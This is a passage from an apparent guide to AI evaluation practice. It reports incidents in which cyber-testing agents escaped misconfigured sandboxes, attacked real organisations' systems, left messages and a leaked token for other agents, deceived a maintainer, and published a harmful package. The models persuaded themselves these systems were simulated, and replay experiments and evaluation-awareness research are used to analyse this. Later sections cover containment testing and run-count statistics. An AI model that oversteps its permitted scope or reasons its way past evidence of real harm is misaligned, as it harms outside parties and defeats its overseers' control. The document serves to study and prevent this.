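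Even with the network condition known, the nine runs are not independent evidence, because information passed over the internet between runs that were supposed to be separate. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol also used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Resetting each container does not remove what an agent has left on a public website.

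AISI had also made mistakes in some prompts, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the permitted scope. This may have encouraged the behaviour, but AISI points out that agents sometimes acted this way even with correct instructions. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems that were not, but did not explain how agents could use the open internet.

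AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic. It stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

### Realism and isolation

The incidents started an argument about whether cybersecurity tests should be online. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, argues in Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that a test has to be as close as possible to the threat it represents. Real attackers use the internet, so a model tested offline may look less dangerous than it would be in their hands. AISI's experience gives this argument some support, because a sealed network with no people on it would not have shown that an agent would try to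 deceive a real maintainer.

The argument for isolation is that an agent with internet access can affect people outside the test, who have not agreed to take part. AISI admits that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agent from succeeding, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable one. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during tests is a matter of "basic control measures". This criticism applies most clearly to Irregular's tests of Claude. Realism is a reason to choose internet access, but it cannot justify access that the customer did not know about and that the prompt told the model it did not have.

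Much of the realism is also available offline. If agents need the internet only for tools and documentation, the evaluator can put copies inside the sandbox. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models using a stored version of the web, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. A stored web also returns the same page in every run, and agents cannot use it to leave information for one another. It is less useful for studying how a model treats live services and the people who use them. Simulated people can partly make up for this, though a model may behave differently if it recognises the simulation.

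Evaluators have moved towards isolation by default. Semafor reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular has cut off internet access completely until it has a new process for containing models. Anthropic now asks partners who test unreleased models without the usual filters to keep the sandbox offline. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner first have to work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its evaluations after adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls. It now grants access only when someone has justified it.

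### Testing the network from inside

The simplest check is to try to reach the internet from the sandbox before the evaluation starts. The evaluator sets up a server on the public internet and tries to contact it from every machine the agent will be able to use, including the simulated targets. In Anthropic's account, the open internet access was on machines that Claude reached as part of the evaluation, so checking only the agent's starting machine might have missed it.

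The evaluator should try each kind of connection the machines support, because a rule that blocks one can leave another open. The evaluator should test name lookups separately. On 20 September, one of OpenAI's models reached the web through a misconfigured DNS server, which translates names into network addresses, and OpenAI suspended its main training work for almost two weeks. The evaluator should also test any tool that runs outside the sandbox on the agent's behalf, such as a web search.

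An invented example shows what the results might look like for a capture-the-flag test:

| Connection | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's machine to the model's endpoint | Works | Works |
| Agent's machine to the simulated target | Works | Fails |
| Agent's machine to the evaluator's public server | Fails | Fails |
| Simulated target to the evaluator's public server | Fails | Works |

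Two rows show problems. The last shows a way out to the internet, and the second shows a broken connection to the target. The broken connection is easier to overlook, but it can affect more than the score. In two of Anthropic's incidents, Claude started looking elsewhere after it had trouble reaching the simulated target. Anthropic therefore asks its partners to confirm before a run that the challenge is solvable.

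A failed connection proves little if the test is broken. The evaluator should run it once with the network open, before any model is present, to confirm it can detect an open path. They should then repeat the test before every evaluation, since a change to one machine can undo a setting that was correct the day before.

Models can find weaknesses that a fixed list of tests misses. Anthropic recommends having the model under test examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI did this on a large scale, and some of its models got out through software flaws that OpenAI then helped to fix. If a model doesn't escape, that shows only that it found no way out on that occasion. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which is voluntary US government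 guidance, includes verifying containment again before anyone resumes work after an incident.

### Recording traffic where the agent cannot change it

These tests will miss some faults, so the evaluator also needs to record the network traffic during the run. The log belongs on the host or on a gateway outside the sandbox, because an agent may have full control of its own machine and could alter or delete a log stored there, even by accident. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the US guidance recommends a strict list of permitted destinations and a monitored gateway for all traffic to them.

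In an offline test, traffic is much easier to judge than a transcript. Irregular's monitors had to separate permitted attacks from forbidden ones, and both look hostile. A traffic monitor only has to check the destination. If the sandbox is supposed to be sealed, any connection to a public address is a fault, regardless of the model's intent or explanation, and the monitor can end the run at the first one. AISI could not have used this rule because it allowed ordinary web traffic, so it would have had to judge the purpose of each connection.

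Evaluators can also plant canaries, which are decoy files, accounts or addresses that no agent has a legitimate reason to touch. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the US agencies suggest them for detecting agents that have gone out of bounds. A canary reveals only the agents that touch it, so evaluators still need the traffic log.

### Names, agreements and the prompt

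Irregular checked the name of its fictional company when it designed the scenario, but anyone can register a matching domain later, so it now plans to repeat the check before each run. The names of invented people, products and software packages are also worth checking before each run. Evaluators can avoid some of these checks by using web addresses that end in .test or .example, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. However, a model may recognise these addresses as signs of a test.

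The developer and the testing company should also agree in writing which machines have internet access, who checks this and who can stop a run. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it settles such matters with outside testers. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that customers also need to be able to find out later whether a faulty configuration affected their runs. To make that possible, the record must include the results of the network test as well as the intended settings, because the intended settings alone would have shown Irregular's tests of Claude as offline.

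Finally, the evaluator should compare every statement about the environment in the prompt with the test results. Anthropic now advises writing network limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the network is misconfigured, the claim becomes false and the model may explain away evidence that it is online, whereas the instruction still applies. The instruction doesn't block access, though, and the Australian government's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), cautions against relying solely on prompts or on safeguards built into the model.

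## Replaying a run to separate chance from cause

A transcript records what a model did in one run, but not how likely the model was to do it or which part of the situation caused it. Resampling can help with both. The evaluator restarts the model many times from a chosen point in the transcript, sometimes after changing the evidence the model is given, and counts how often each continuation occurs. In September 2026 Anthropic published the results of resampling incidents in which Claude models attacked real organisations from machines wrongly connected to the internet. The results led Anthropic to revise its first explanation.

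### How resampling works

Suppose the agent repairing the login system deleted a failing test at step 40. The evaluator wants to know whether this was a fluke and what prompted it.

1. They cut the transcript just before step 40 and keep everything up to that point.
2. They make a second version with one change. For example, they might remove a line in a tool output warning that time is running out. They could also add a message from the user or insert a sentence into the model's reasoning, which is called a prefill.
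3. They restart the model from each version many times, with the same settings but fresh random draws. If the continuations last several steps, the evaluator also needs a restored copy of the sandbox, or another model to write plausible tool outputs.
4. They grade every continuation by the same rule, usually with a language model.
5. They compare how often the deletion occurs in each version.

If the agent deletes the test in 4 of 100 unedited continuations, the original deletion was an unlikely draw, whereas 90 of 100 would mean the context up to step 40 had already made it very likely. A fall from 90 to 15 after the edit would mean the warning was a large part of the cause. The evaluator can also cut the transcript at step 30 or 20 to find out when the deletion became likely.

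The rate from a replay is Pr(b = 1 | C₄₀), where b is 1 if the agent deletes the test and C₄₀ is the context at step 40. This rate can be very different from p(c), the rate in new runs. If only one new run in 50 reaches a context like C₄₀, and the agent deletes the test in 90% of those, then 1.8% of new runs reach such a context and end in a deletion.

### A stop that rarely happened again

In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model was still working when its simulated target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for the target elsewhere and reached the internet. It used about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and decided it was a sealed replica. It then attacked neighbouring machines, which belonged to outsiders, and got into one. At action 1,238 it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

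In July, Anthropic had cited this stop as a reason for cautious optimism, since only the newest of the three models had stopped by itself. But when Anthropic restarted the model from that point and let it take up to 10 actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of replays, so the original run had ended unusually well. The model's earlier mistake was more typical. In replays of the period when it was testing its surroundings, it wrongly concluded 75% of the time that they were simulated.

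Anthropic then repeated the replays from action 1,238 with various changes.

| Change to the transcript | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's name and other details made to look fake | 0% |
| Inserted thought that the environment is simulated | 0% |
| Inserted neutral thought | 14% |
| Inserted thought that the environment is real | 100% |

The neutral thought is a control for the effect of inserting any thought at all. The model stopped more often after it than in the unedited replays, which suggests that an inserted thought can change behaviour even if it takes no side. One possible reason is that the inserted text replaces something the model would have written itself, such as an argument for continuing. The baseline for the other two inserted thoughts is therefore the 14% stopping rate after the neutral thought. Compared with that baseline, the claim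 that the environment was real raised the rate by 86 percentage points, and the claim that it was simulated lowered it by 14.

Evaluators need enough replays to tell whether the rise from 5.5% to 14% is more than chance. With 200 replays in each condition, the counts would be 11 and 28, a gap that chance would rarely produce. With 50, they would be about 3 and 7, which could easily be chance.

The inserted sentence appeared in the model's context as its own conclusion, so the 100% result shows only how the model acts once it has concluded that the environment is real. It doesn't show that real evidence would lead the model to that conclusion, and in most unedited replays the company's real name was not enough to make it stop.

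Another experiment pointed to a cause that evaluators can remove, the lack of explicit permission to stop. Anthropic changed the instructions to say that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment made the task impossible. In replays from the point where the model discovered that its target was down, it gave up within four turns every time. In replays from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task after accidentally breaking its target, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented it. It tried seven more times during the run.

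### Whether the model would have stopped later

A rate of 5.5% within 10 actions does not tell an evaluator how often the model would stop eventually. If every window of 10 actions gave it a fresh and independent 5.5% chance, the chance of stopping within n windows would be

1 − (1 − 0.055)ⁿ

The model would probably stop within 20 windows, or 200 actions, with a chance of about 68%. But it would take 18 windows on average to stop, and it could do a lot of damage in that time.

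The windows may not be independent. Suppose that soon after the restart the model writes down either that the company is off limits or that everything it can reach is part of the exercise, and follows that note for the rest of the run. If it has a 5.5% chance of writing that the company is off limits, its chance of stopping is 5.5% after one window and still 5.5% after 20.

There are also cases in between. If a fifth of continuations remained responsive to new evidence, with a 27.5% chance of stopping in each window, and the rest never stopped, then 5.5% of all continuations would again stop in the first window, and about 20% would have stopped after 20 windows.

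Anthropic says it does not know whether the decisions are mostly independent or mostly correlated. Longer replays could help settle this. The evaluator would count how many of the continuations that did not stop in the first window stopped in the second. If the rate stayed near 5.5%, the decisions would look independent. If it fell sharply, most of the remaining continuations would probably never stop.

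Another of Anthropic's experiments gives some reason to expect correlation. The researchers inserted a message reminding Claude Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in the context, the model stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. If a model's recent actions make it more likely to carry on, a model that has passed up one chance to stop may be less likely to take the next.

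### What the models treated as real

A model's belief about whether it is being tested can affect its behaviour as much as a setting or a tool can. Evaluators can only infer this belief from what the model writes, how it answers when asked, its internal activations and how it acts when the evidence changes. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package during its run, and in that case these sources conflicted.

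Anthropic showed each tool output from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, one at a time and without the context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model clearly made that judgement in its reasoning only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. It described 72% of the outputs as simulated and did not address the question for the remaining 27%. If the percentages all refer to the same outputs, the model called at least half of them simulated even though a copy judged them real.

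Part of this gap is reasonable. The prompt had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, while the copies were not told this. A person who trusted the organisers of an exercise would also need more than one odd detail to conclude that the organisers were wrong. But the evidence from each output should accumulate. If the prompt made a simulation 1,000 times more likely than the real internet, and each output was twice as likely to come from the real internet, ten independent outputs would cancel the prompt's effect. Mythos 5 saw far more than ten outputs and became more confident that it was in a simulation.

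Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. The rate later fell almost to zero, then jumped to about 40% after the harness condensed the conversation for the second time. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise.

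When the researchers added signs that the internet was real just before the decision to publish, the model's statements changed but its actions did not. The share of replays in which it said that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it still took actions outside the sandbox about 45% of the time. It stopped publishing the package by the original route only when a tool output stated explicitly that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

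For Claude Opus 4.7, resampling separated two possible causes. The model wrote that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic added evidence on each point.

| Change to the transcript | Any contact with the real site | Attempts to change data, bypass a login or scan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Domain record of a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
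| Notice on the site that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Signs that the model lacked permission made a difference, but more proof that the company was real made almost none. The model's own answers would have been a poor guide to this. When the researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time, but when they asked who had granted the authorisation, it said every time that it had none.

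### How Anthropic revised its explanation

On 30 July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the models' tendency to act as their developers intend). It said Claude had attacked real systems because it believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were simulated. The main evidence was that this belief appeared in the models' reasoning. Anthropic cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

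In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, in which it keeps trying to finish the task even if that could cause harm. Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated sandbox.

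The revision matters most for Mythos 5. If the July account was right, correcting the model's false belief that its environment was simulated should have stopped the attack. In the replays, raising the model's stated doubts had little effect, and it stopped reliably only when told outright that the environment was real. This does not prove that the model already knew, and Anthropic found no sign that it was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Anthropic's researchers also used a tool that translates activations into written descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions in which the model called its environment simulated, the description suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic regards this as weak evidence because the tool can produce false descriptions.

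### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, measured both kinds in six models with published weights. To look for unstated awareness, they built a probe, a simple formula that turns a model's activations into a score. They derived it from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt said the model was talking to a real user and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then tested whether the probe could tell ordinary conversations from benchmark questions about honesty. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored above 0.7 for every model at the best layer.

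The models rarely mentioned being tested. A judge model labelled at least 93.9% of each model's answers as showing no sign of awareness. The probe also did not predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no stronger than the correlation for a random direction in the activations.

If the probe measures awareness, an evaluator who searches transcripts for remarks about testing could therefore miss most of it. But the probe may partly pick up differences in subject and style between benchmark questions and user conversations.

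Other measurements give similar results, though some are thinly documented. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tested open-weight models on scenarios designed to provoke misaligned behaviour and reports almost no stated awareness in most of them. It also concludes that awareness depends more on whether the task is plausible than on whether the scenario is realistic. *Claude knows when you're testing it*, a blog post summarising Anthropic's research, puts unstated awareness at below 1% in real conversations and 16% to 26% in safety evaluations.

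Outside testers usually cannot read a model's activations. In *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, Aranguri proposes using the model's output probabilities to detect evaluation awareness instead of waiting for the model to mention a test. Testers with grey-box access could do this. Reading the model's reasoning may also become less useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

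### What happens when evaluators suppress it

Measuring awareness does not show whether it affects behaviour, so researchers also raise or lower it, usually by steering, which means adding a pattern to the model's activations while it runs. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, steering towards "evaluation" made the models mention tests more often, raising the judge's average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

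In safety tests, the usual worry is that a model behaves better because it recognises the test, and some results fit this. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that when Anthropic suppressed features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but results on other evaluations changed little. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a blog review that quotes the company's findings, includes Anthropic's alternative explanation that asking whether a request is a test may help the model recognise misuse, even in real use. Suppressing awareness would then weaken a real safeguard. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported hints of evaluation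 awareness with "only modest behavioral effects".

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, identified the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences in which a model mentioned a test and the rest of its reasoning. They then held 5,000 of these neurons at their average value from the rest of the reasoning. Before this change, between 12.6% and 51.8% of answers mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. Afterwards, at most 1.4% did. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

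In one model, QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell, even in answers that would not have mentioned a test anyway. The loss of remarks about testing explained only 4% to 10% of that fall. About half of it occurred because the same neurons also contribute directly to refusing. Preserving that contribution restored about half of the lost refusals while the remarks stayed suppressed.

This is a serious objection to using a steered model to predict how the deployed one will behave. If refusals drop after steering, the model may have been refusing only because it recognised the test, or the steering may have damaged its ability to refuse. Feng and colleagues' result suggests the damage can be large, though they measured it in only one model.

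What the model thinks a test is for also affects its behavior. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates cases in which Qwen3-32B reasoned that someone was testing its abilities from cases in which it reasoned that someone was testing its limits. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the ability cases. An evaluator who reported only how often the model mentioned a test would hide this difference.

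Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. In September Anthropic built simulated versions of the hacking exercises, with no solution inside the permitted scope, and ran them 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had treated some part of the situation as fake, so the rates may overstate how often these models would take such actions against systems they believed were real. But the original incidents show that a model can misjudge whether a system is real.

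### The limits of a replay

When Anthropic replayed several turns, another Claude model wrote the tool outputs. A simulated website may respond differently from a real one, or contain small errors that make it look fake. If this affects all conditions equally, comparisons between them can still be valid even if the measured rates are wrong. The problem is more serious if the edit concerns whether the environment is real, because unrealistic outputs could weaken the evidence the evaluator added.

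Replays also start with everything the model had already done, including harmful actions, which can make it more likely to continue them. The problem is worse when evaluators use a transcript to test another model, because that model continues from actions it might never have taken. Opus 5 declined to proceed in every replay that started where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, but almost always went ahead when the replay started where the research model began to attack its neighbours. Anthropic therefore doesn't treat these results as a reliable estimate of how newer models would behave, and ran its simulated exercises from the beginning. Those exercises have a different bias, because the automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour.

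Grading adds another source of error. Anthropic's researchers read through flagged outputs but could not check every decision by the grading models, and they trust comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates. The grader recorded no stops in two of the research model's conditions, so probably few of the stops behind the 5.5% were false positives. It could still have missed some less obvious stops, such as when a model drifted back to harmless work without saying so.

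More replays make the estimate for one point in one transcript more precise, but they provide little evidence about other runs. Anthropic notes that repeated draws from the same actions are highly correlated, so more of them add little statistical precision. The Opus 4.7 incident involved four runs, and Anthropic studied the one with the most aggressive actions in the most depth. That run may not be typical of the four.

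Replay can identify causes only within the transcript. To investigate the role of training, Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with a version that branched off midway through training and received a wider range of exercises in respecting boundaries. On a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, that version averaged about 2.8 and Mythos 5 about 4.1. Only a developer can run such a comparison, but Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can examine the evidence the model saw and try their own edits on models they can access.

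## Choosing the number of runs for a score

A replay estimates how likely a model is to continue in a certain way from one point in one transcript. Many published findings are instead mean scores over a set of tasks. If an evaluator repeats the whole test, the score will usually change a little. The number of runs they need depends on what they want to learn from the score.

### Three sources of uncertainty

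A mean score is uncertain for three reasons:

- **Tasks.** Another set of login bugs might have been easier or harder.
- **Runs.** The agent might solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.
- **Session.** All the runs in a session share some conditions, such as a slow server or an unannounced update that week.

With n tasks and K runs per task in one session, the variance of the score is

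Var(score) = σ²_task / n + σ²_run / (nK) + σ²_session

Here σ²_task is the variance of the success probability p across tasks, σ²_run is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, and σ²_session is the variance of the shift that each session adds to all its results. The standard error is the square root of the total. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the terms for tasks and runs, and *InfiCoEvalChain* (2026) adds a separate term for the configuration that a whole evaluation shares.

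More tasks reduce the first two terms, and more runs per task reduce only the second. Neither reduces the session term. If a slow server lowers every task's chance of success by 2 points, the average will be 2 points too low however many results go into it. To reduce the session term, the evaluator has to run the test in several sessions, which divides σ²_session by the number of sessions if their shifts are independent.

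### An example with 100 tasks

Suppose a model has a success probability of 0.9 on 50 tasks and 0.3 on the other 50. Its expected score is 60%. The probabilities lie 0.3 above or below the mean, so σ²_task is 0.09. The average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7 is 0.15, which is σ²_run. Leaving out the session for now, the standard errors in points are:

| Question | One run per task | Ten runs per task |
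|---|---|---|
| How would the model score on new tasks of this kind? | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| How would the model score on the same 100 tasks again? | 3.9 | 1.2 |

An evaluator making a claim about the model's coding ability needs the figures for new tasks. The figures for the same tasks leave out σ²_task and are suited to reproducing a published score or checking whether an endpoint has changed. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error for new tasks would not fall below 3.0 points.

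Treating the 1,000 runs as 1,000 independent results gives a standard error of 1.5 points, which is too small for estimating the score on new tasks and too large for estimating it on the same ones. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this error in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, using 16 models, 99 programming problems and five runs per problem and prompt. Intervals that treated the runs as independent were typically about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the same ones. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

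If sessions also shift the score with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error for the same tasks, with ten runs each in one session, rises from 1.2 to 2.3. Increasing the number of tasks to 1,000 only lowers it to 2.0. Spreading the ten runs over ten sessions with the original tasks lowers it to 1.4 without adding runs.

### How large session effects are

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a dated version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. Daily and weekly patterns accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages and moved the average score by 14 points from peak to trough. The researchers suggest server load as a cause but did not test this. If an evaluator had collected 1,000 answers in one afternoon, the standard error would have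 been 0.8 points, but the score could have been several points away from the three-month average. The study covers only one problem and one model, so the pattern may be weaker for an average over many tasks.

*ReasonBENCH* (2025) found much smaller effects. Differences between whole repeats of a test made up 0.6% to 1.2% of the variance in individual results. Even this small amount of variance can matter for a mean score, because averaging over tasks does not reduce it. In the example above, a single result has a variance of 0.24, and 0.6% of that corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.8 points.

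Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, and it advises running public coding evaluations at several times and on several days. This does not average out the effects of choices that stay the same in every session, such as the program that serves the model. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) compared programs for serving the same models. The programs themselves accounted for about 39% of the variance in scores under default settings, and the rest came from sampling and the programs' different defaults. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recommends averaging over several such choices or reporting how much the result depends on them. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical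 reported standard errors are 40% to 60% too small. If so, the error bars should be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

### 60,000 runs on one benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much agents' scores vary from run to run. They tested three models in two harnesses, at each model's recommended temperature and at 0. They ran the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times with each of these twelve configurations, for 60,000 task runs in total.

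Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. It was above 1.5 points in three of the six configurations at temperature 0, where rounding in the server still causes variation. A published gain of 2 or 3 points from one run of each agent could therefore be due to chance.

Independent chance on each task could explain this variation. If an agent had the same 34% chance of solving each of the 500 tasks, its score would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, or less if the tasks differed in difficulty. The standard deviations for all twelve configurations were below the limits calculated this way from their own scores, so there is no sign of a large session effect. Changing the harness made a much larger difference for one model, Devstral-2. At its recommended temperature, it scored 63.5% in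 one harness and 34.9% in the other.

The runs diverged almost immediately. For DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding agents, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1 and 56 at temperature 0. In one task at temperature 0, two runs of Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning about Django, a web framework. One then continued with "Let me search", guessed which file it needed, and later put its change in the wrong place. The other continued with "Let me check", searched the whole directory, and solved the task. The different wording may not have caused the different outcomes, since the runs could also have diverged later for other reasons. Resampling from each version would help settle this.

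Bjarnason and colleagues recommend several runs per task, with the number chosen by a power calculation. To detect a true difference Δ between two agents 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, each agent needs about

2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

runs of the whole benchmark, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ at 1.5 points, that means 9 runs for a 2-point difference and 36 for a 1-point difference. This calculation covers only chance between runs, so it shows whether one agent is better on these 500 tasks. The advantage might not carry over to new ones.

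Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the number of runs. Miller points out that it changes the model's behaviour and can turn random variation between runs into variation between tasks, which more runs cannot average out. Suppose each of the 100 tasks in the example depended on a choice between two tokens. At temperature 0, the model would always solve the 50 easier tasks and never the others. Its score would fall from 60% to 50%, and the standard error for new tasks would be 5.0 points no matter how many times the evaluator ran the test.

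### Success at least once and success every time

Bjarnason and colleagues also recommend reporting two measures besides the mean score. One, called pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. The other, written pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. For a task with success probability p, they are

at least one: 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

all: pᵏ

and the benchmark figure is the average over tasks. In the 100-task example with five runs, the model solves 91.6% of tasks at least once but only 29.6% every time. The mean score alone is not enough to work these out. A model with a probability of 0.6 on every task would also score 60%, but the figures would be 99.0% and 7.8%.

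In practice the evaluator does not know p, so they make more than k runs and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. If an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 runs, half of the 252 possible groups of five contain no failure, so the estimated probability of five successes in five runs is 0.5.

DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in the R2E-Gym harness. It solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five runs and 15.5% in all five. *SWE-agent* (2024) shows that the average can be stable even when the set of solved tasks changes between runs. GPT-4 averaged 17.9% over six runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, but it solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once.

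Counting a task as solved if at least one run succeeds suits a claim about capability, especially if the user can try repeatedly and recognise a success, as an attacker who needs one working exploit can. This score can be misleading if the user cannot tell which answer is right, or if guessing works. Five random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 76% of the time. Requiring every run to succeed suits a claim about reliability, such as whether a company can let the agent repair login systems unsupervised. For harmful behaviour, the evaluator should count the runs in which the harm occurs, since even one in k may be too many.

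### Comparing two models on the same tasks

If two models attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract their results task by task and calculate the standard error from those differences. This is called a paired comparison. It is more precise because a task that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and the shared difficulty cancels out:

Var(mean difference) = (Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n

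Here A and B are the models' results on a single task, and the covariance measures how much they rise and fall together.

Suppose a second model is 5 points better than the first on every one of the 100 tasks. The standard error of the difference, in points and for new tasks, would be:

| Analysis | One run per task | Ten runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6.8 | 4.6 |
| Paired | 5.4 | 1.7 |

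Only the paired comparison with ten runs would reliably detect the 5-point advantage. With real models, the tasks that are hard for one are less consistently hard for the other, so pairing helps less. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest statistically significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

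Wang found that randomness in the answers usually adds more uncertainty to a paired difference than the choice of questions, so repeated runs help a lot. But Zhou and colleagues found that even unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for a single model's score by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. Both findings can be right because pairing removes much of the variation in question difficulty, which dominates the uncertainty in a single score. Zhou and colleagues also used a low temperature of 0.3, and about 80% of their problems were solved in either all five runs or none.

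Pairing can remove part of the session effect too, if the evaluator alternates between the models.

### Related tasks and small test sets

These formulas treat the tasks as independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of similar tasks. The reading test DROP, for example, has several questions about each passage, and Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard errors.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems from a collection with many variants of each template. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Using fewer sources had a smaller effect on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. On that benchmark, 40 tasks from two projects were about as informative as 26 chosen at random.

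The usual remedy is to resample whole groups when calculating the interval, but this fails when there are only a few groups. In Qiu's tests, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% with two projects. Estimating the similarity within groups from other data, such as public results for earlier models, worked better.

Statisticians also disagree about small test sets. The standard 95% interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results are approximately normal. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that this interval is unreliable below a few hundred tasks. If a model solves 19 of 20 tasks, the standard interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%, while the Wilson interval, designed for proportions,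 runs from 76% to 99%. In the paper's simulations with 100 tasks, the standard 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which did better on small sets and no worse on large ones.

Wang considers the normal approximation adequate above about 100 questions. At that size, the choice of interval matters less than whether the evaluator has accounted for related tasks, which can double or triple the standard error. With 20 or 30 tasks, the case for Wilson or Bayesian intervals is strong. But the Wilson interval assumes independent results, so it does not suit pooled results from several runs of each task. For those, the evaluator can use a Bayesian model with a separate success probability for each task.

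### More tasks or more runs

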